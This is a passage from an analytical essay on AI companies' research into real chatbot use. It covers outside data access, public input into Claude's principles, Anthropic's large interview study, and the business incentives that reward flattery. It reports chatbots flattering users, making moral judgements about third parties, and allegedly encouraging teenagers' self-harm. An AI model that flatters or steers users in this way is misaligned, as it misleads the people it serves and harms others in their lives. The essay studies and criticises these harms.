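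American proposals have mostly concerned social media. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023. It would have given researchers approved by the National Science Foundation access to social media companies' data, but Congress passed neither version. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) argued for similar access to data on AI use. More recently, according to MINT Research, the policy writer Anton Leicht proposed requiring AI developers to share detailed usage data with official statistical agencies. Those agencies also have records of jobs and wages, so they could study what usage data alone can't show, such as whether firms hire fewer people after adopting AI.

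Courts can force disclosure on a much larger scale. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the news publishers suing it over copyright, about 800 times as many as the AI Observatory has. However, the publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and confidentiality rules stop them from sharing the chats with anyone studying something else. The eight states now suing OpenAI over harm to users could ask for evidence much more relevant to usage research, and some of it might become public, as Meta's cancelled Facebook experiment did.

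| Route | Who picks the question | Who holds the chats | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Researchers, within what the tool can run | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Signals | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| AI Observatory and other public datasets | Researchers | Researchers and dataset hosts | Users, unless someone collected their chats without asking |
| Donated histories | Researchers | Researchers or a recruitment firm | Each user |
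| Digital Services Act | Researchers, if they study systemic risks | The company, which must give access | The regulator |
| Lawsuits | The parties | The company and its opponents' lawyers | The judge |

OpenAI's approach gives outsiders the least say over the questions, but anyone can use it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced downloadable figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can match these with other economic data without asking permission, but they can't add activities or ask how users felt.

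Researchers could also combine two of these routes. Anthropic says it is looking for better ways for outsiders to develop their questions in advance, and WildChat is poorly suited to this. If a panel like the one at Rutgers recruited Claude users, researchers could test their questions on real Claude chats that they had permission to read. With a thousand such chats, they could estimate the accuracy of Claude's labels to within about three percentage points before Anthropic ran the same questions on 250,000 conversations that nobody outside the company can read.

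## Do the studies answer the sociotechnical critique?

Outside checks would make the companies' figures more trustworthy, but they would not be enough to answer the sociotechnical critique. Critics also want developers to study systems in use, look beyond the chat, let affected people help decide what counts as harm, and make decisions depend on the findings. Usage research best meets the first of these demands.

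### Out of the laboratory

Company research on safety was still mostly about models in the laboratory in 2025, when Strauss, Moure and colleagues tried to measure the imbalance in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They then used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety or reliability. They split the credit for papers written across several institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

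They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses of a finished product, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". About 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4 per cent) matched, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6 per cent). Only six company papers were about influence on people's behaviour, and neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

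A keyword search is a crude measure. It would count a paper that tested a model on clinicians' exam questions, even if no clinician had ever used the model. It could miss a study of lonely users, because the chosen words didn't include "loneliness" or "dependence". The universities' figure complicates the explanation that Strauss and colleagues favour, that companies avoid research that could hurt their business. University researchers have less reason to protect a product but did only slightly better, probably in large part because they lack data.

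The count ended in March 2025, the month OpenAI and MIT released their studies of emotional reliance. Strauss and colleagues had also complained that Anthropic's analysis tool covered people using its app but not businesses using the API. That September Anthropic published figures on API use and released the data behind them. Anthropic's research page now lists 25 posts under Societal Impacts and 26 under Economics, which together match the 51 under Alignment. Some of the Societal Impacts and Economics posts don't analyse real use, so their total overstates the amount of research on it, but the subject is no longer marginal at Anthropic.

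Some critics doubt that the companies report everything they see. *AI Fiction in the Wild* argues that the companies guard the data and have "little financial motivation" to be forthright. More than a third of the English conversations in WildChat asked for fiction, and a tenth were sexually explicit. The main company reports don't suggest such high shares. But 2 per cent of the people asking for fiction accounted for over 80 per cent of those conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per person, fiction's share fell from 34 to 7.1 per cent. A company whose users log in can make that correction more reliably than outsiders, who must guess which internet addresses belong to the same person.

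Companies now study what people do with their products, which answers critics who said the companies tested only models. But they mostly see the user's side. If the judge in Selbst and colleagues' example consulted a chatbot, its developer could study the judge's questions, but not what happened to the defendant.

### The landlord's side

Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people, partly because chats don't show what users do with Claude's answers or how they feel about them. Anthropic first tested it on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

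The interviews describe events that no transcript would show. A technical support specialist in the United States reported being laid off because the company wanted to replace them with an AI system. A South Korean user talked to Claude instead of a friend when the friendship became strained, and lost the friend. Some answers also provide evidence about people who weren't interviewed. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average interviewee to say they had seen AI weaken someone's thinking, presumably their students'.

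Researchers have also started to connect usage data to records from outside the product. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) links companies' overall use of ChatGPT Enterprise to their published finances, which could help show whether firms that use AI heavily do better. But a firm's accounts don't cover the job applicants it no longer needs, and better results among heavy users might only mean that successful firms buy AI sooner.

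Experiments could separate those explanations, but outsiders can rarely run them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that private companies collect and control the data, and that what Anthropic had released was too aggregated to be much use to academics. A developer could give a new feature to a random half of its business customers and follow both halves for a year, but a university economist would have to persuade the developer to do it.

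People who don't use the product are even harder to study. In the disempowerment study, Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude made moral judgements for users, it most often judged another person in the user's life, such as a partner it called "toxic". That partner may have no account, has no feedback button for the conversation, and probably doesn't know it took place.

University researchers have come closer to measuring this harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people became less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic model. This may be because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The experiments measured what users intended to do, but not how the other person fared.

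Mr Baird, the landlord in Marta Oduya's invented story, is a third party too. If AI lets every tenant send a polished letter asking for more time, landlords may stop taking such letters seriously. A tenant who writes her own clumsy letter would then be worse off because of a product she has never used. No sample of conversations, however large, could reveal this. Researchers would have to survey landlords and tenants, including those without accounts. Privacy rules for chat logs don't prevent a developer from paying for that survey, so it has less excuse for this gap than for most others.

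### Rules from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic's most serious attempt to share decisions with the public came before most of its usage studies. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wanted the public to have a say in how AI models behave because it expected these models to shape how people work and communicate. The two organisations asked a sample of Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

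Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public. They recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, and who had at least heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and requests that a list of principles couldn't meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

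Polis sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about three quarters of all voters would support it, given the study's groups of 708 and 386 people. But its score would be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, far below the 0.723 it needed to make the list. That threshold was arbitrary, because the researchers kept adding the highest-scoring statements until the public's list had 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

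*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, welcomes the process as more democratic but calls it a kind of majority rule. The scoring method protects only minorities that are large and distinct enough to form one of the groups. If 2 per cent of each group were blind and all of them opposed a rule that 95 per cent of everyone else supported, the rule would score 0.87 and pass easily.

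Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other Anthropic's. This let them attribute differences between the models to the lists. Companies haven't published that kind of comparison for changes prompted by usage research. About half the ideas on the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model on tests of maths and general knowledge. Human raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's list for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

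The model that followed the public's rules reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than Anthropic's model did, by two or three points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to take sides.

So the votes did change a model, but an experimental one. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle, on respect for disability rights, from the project. Anthropic (2023) had claimed in a policy memo that the method increased representation, accountability and transparency. The claim about accountability is the weakest, because participants couldn't make Anthropic adopt their list.

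Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't addressed public input into organisational or governance decisions, and worried that their work might distract from it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants could say that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but not which should take priority when a lonely user asks whether their friends are avoiding them.

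The same method could be applied more directly to usage research. Anthropic's researchers decided for themselves that calling a partner "toxic" without asking what the user wants counts as a risk to the user's judgement. A representative group could vote on such definitions before a study begins. None of the large company studies seems to have done this.

### What the interviewer asked

The December 2025 interviews were far larger, covering 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week. The AI interviewer asked what they would want AI to do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. It adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude then assigned each person's main hope to one category, and their worries to as many as applied.

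Many people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked why they wanted it, they talked about time with their families. About 81 per cent said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. People who valued its emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A simple survey question about satisfaction would miss this mixture of feelings.

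Anthropic found that 67 per cent of respondents viewed AI positively. It acknowledges that they were active users who had already found Claude useful, and that asking about hopes first may have made their answers more positive. People who had tried Claude and disliked it, or refused to use it, were mostly absent.

One participant published the whole exchange in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. They told the interviewer that a chatbot had once made a bad period worse by encouraging them to dwell on their insecurities, and suggested more protection for inexperienced users and children. The interviewer thanked them and said that Anthropic would publish its findings and "use this to build Claude in a way that reflects what we've learned".

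Anthropic's report on the interviews is less specific than that promise suggests, and it doesn't name any change to Claude that resulted from them. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, supported work it was already doing and raised new questions. They also led Anthropic to announce a study of Claude's effects on wellbeing over time.

Being interviewed can give people some influence. Open questions let them raise subjects that the company hadn't thought of, and 80,508 answers are harder to ignore than ten. But Anthropic wrote the questions, sorted the answers and decided what to do about them. Participants couldn't see or discuss one another's answers during the interview, and nothing they said could bind the company. In the 2023 project, by contrast, a statement that scored highly enough went into the training of a model whether or not Anthropic's staff liked it, though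 that project gave participants a say over something much smaller than the interviews covered.

### Which decisions the findings reach

Findings about users have mostly affected how the models reply. Anthropic wrote training data to reduce flattery in relationship advice, and OpenAI added emotional reliance to the tests it runs before a release. These changes matter to the people in those conversations, but each company still sells much the same product to the same customers.

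Findings have influenced releases much less. User data had supported launching the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. The company shelved erotic chat for lack of research, not because a study had found harm.

When Anthropic promised that its Institute would shape the company's decisions, its example of a changed release came from analyses of cyber threats, which could already delay a model. A better test of that promise would be whether the Institute's work changes a profitable product that doesn't help hackers but makes some users lonelier.

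### Measuring before changing

Lab researchers can reasonably answer that a company has to find a problem before it can fix it. Designers' hunches are often wrong. OpenAI's trial with MIT showed that a company that restricted voice chat, expecting speech to be more emotional than typing, would have targeted the wrong feature. Sharma and colleagues found the potential for disempowerment concentrated in conversations about relationships and health, so engineers know where to look first. They also published their prompts and categories so that other developers could run the same measurements on their own chatbots. The results would be far more informative if several companies used the same test than if each used its own.

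The critics reply that lack of evidence isn't always what holds companies back. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over claims that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Meta afterwards loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its own bots. It could already tell from the lawsuits, without a better classifier, that such products might be risky for some users.

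Each argument is right about a different decision. When a product is already in use and a company wants to adjust its replies, careful measurement is worth a few weeks' delay, because a careless fix can make them worse. But before a launch there are no users to measure, so a company that always waits for usage data before it limits a feature has to get that evidence from the first people who use it. OpenAI's decision on erotic chat shows that a company can wait for research instead.

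### What retraining can't reach

A more serious objection is that companies study the harms they can fix by adjusting the model, and do not examine the business model, the pace of development or the ownership of AI. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies increasingly treat bias, for example, as a matter of the model's personality, to be corrected before release, when it also raises practical questions, such as whether a hiring tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

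Anthropic's own interviews help to test the objection. The first two columns below show some of the worries that people raised. The third is a rough judgement of how far a change to Claude could help:

| Worry | Share of interviewees | How far retraining could help |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | 26.7% | A lot |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Very little |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% | Partly |
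| Weak laws and oversight | 14.7% | Not at all |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Very little |
| Too many restrictions | 11.7% | A lot |
| Isolation and dependence | 11.2% | Partly |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% | A lot |

People mentioned jobs about twice as often as sycophancy, but the clearest case of Anthropic acting on a usage study concerns sycophancy. The company may have chosen the easier problem, but a rare harm can be severe, and it makes sense to fix what you can. Either way, changes to the model alone won't satisfy people who worry about their jobs.

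The objection is too strong if it means that companies ignore these subjects. Anthropic has published a series of reports on work, and its Institute's agenda includes some radical questions, such as whether AI companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads through each sector of the economy, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. Another is how to share the gains more widely. The company's planned Public Benefit Fund would affect ownership, although Anthropic would own the fund.

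But Anthropic has not yet had to give up much to pursue these questions. It can study how AI spreads through law firms while selling to as many of them as possible. It delayed training its next model because of security and alignment, not because its economists had found that workers needed more time. Critics could reasonably change their minds if a developer published a finding about jobs and, because of it, sold less of a product or sold it more slowly.

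### When people like the harmful answer

Commercial incentives may also discourage developers from fixing even the problems that retraining can solve. Sharma and colleagues called users' approval of potentially disempowering conversations a "troubling incentive structure". In the university experiments on sycophancy, people trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

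A small preference for flattery can make a large difference over time. Suppose a candid chatbot keeps 90 per cent of its customers each month and a flattering rival keeps 92 per cent. If neither gains new ones, after a year the candid chatbot has 28 per cent of its original customers and the flattering one has 37 per cent, nearly a third more. A company can therefore face pressure to flatter users even if no manager wants them to be misled.

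In *Selling Sycophancy*, an essay responding to Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Kerns thinks sycophancy is worse in companion apps. Anthropic treats flattery as a fault and trains against it, but Kerns argues that customers of an app selling an artificial partner are paying for constant agreement. Kerns regards the 25 per cent rate that Anthropic found in conversations about relationships as a minimum for AI in general, since Claude's makers at least try to suppress flattery. The reasoning is plausible, but Kerns has no figures from companion apps, and some of them may handle disagreement better than expected. The argument's strongest point is that research by the most careful companies reveals little about the products where the problem may be greatest.

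Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic published its unfavourable results and trained Claude to flatter less. More than one in ten interviewees raised sycophancy as a concern without being asked about it. One American said that Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of their family and should have been more critical. People may enjoy agreement in the moment and still want a chatbot that tells them the truth, and a company could earn money by letting them choose candour in advance. Sharma and colleagues leave open a less hopeful explanation, that many people simply want to defer.

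Strauss and colleagues would change the incentives by making disclosure compulsory. They propose that companies give vetted academics limited samples of privacy-protected data from high-risk uses, and give accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand whatever they needed. The proposal is modeled on the rule that banks must report suspicious transactions. The law protects banks from being sued over reports they make in good faith, and Strauss and colleagues want similar protection for AI companies and researchers.

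That protection would give OpenAI's lawyers less reason to advise it to stop looking for harm. It would need to be narrow, though. A bank that reports money laundering is protected for making the report, but not for helping the launderer, and an AI company shouldn't escape responsibility for hurting someone because it disclosed the statistics. Disclosure also wouldn't stop a rival from winning customers by flattering them. Removing that advantage would require a law that sets the same limits for every company, including the makers of companion apps.
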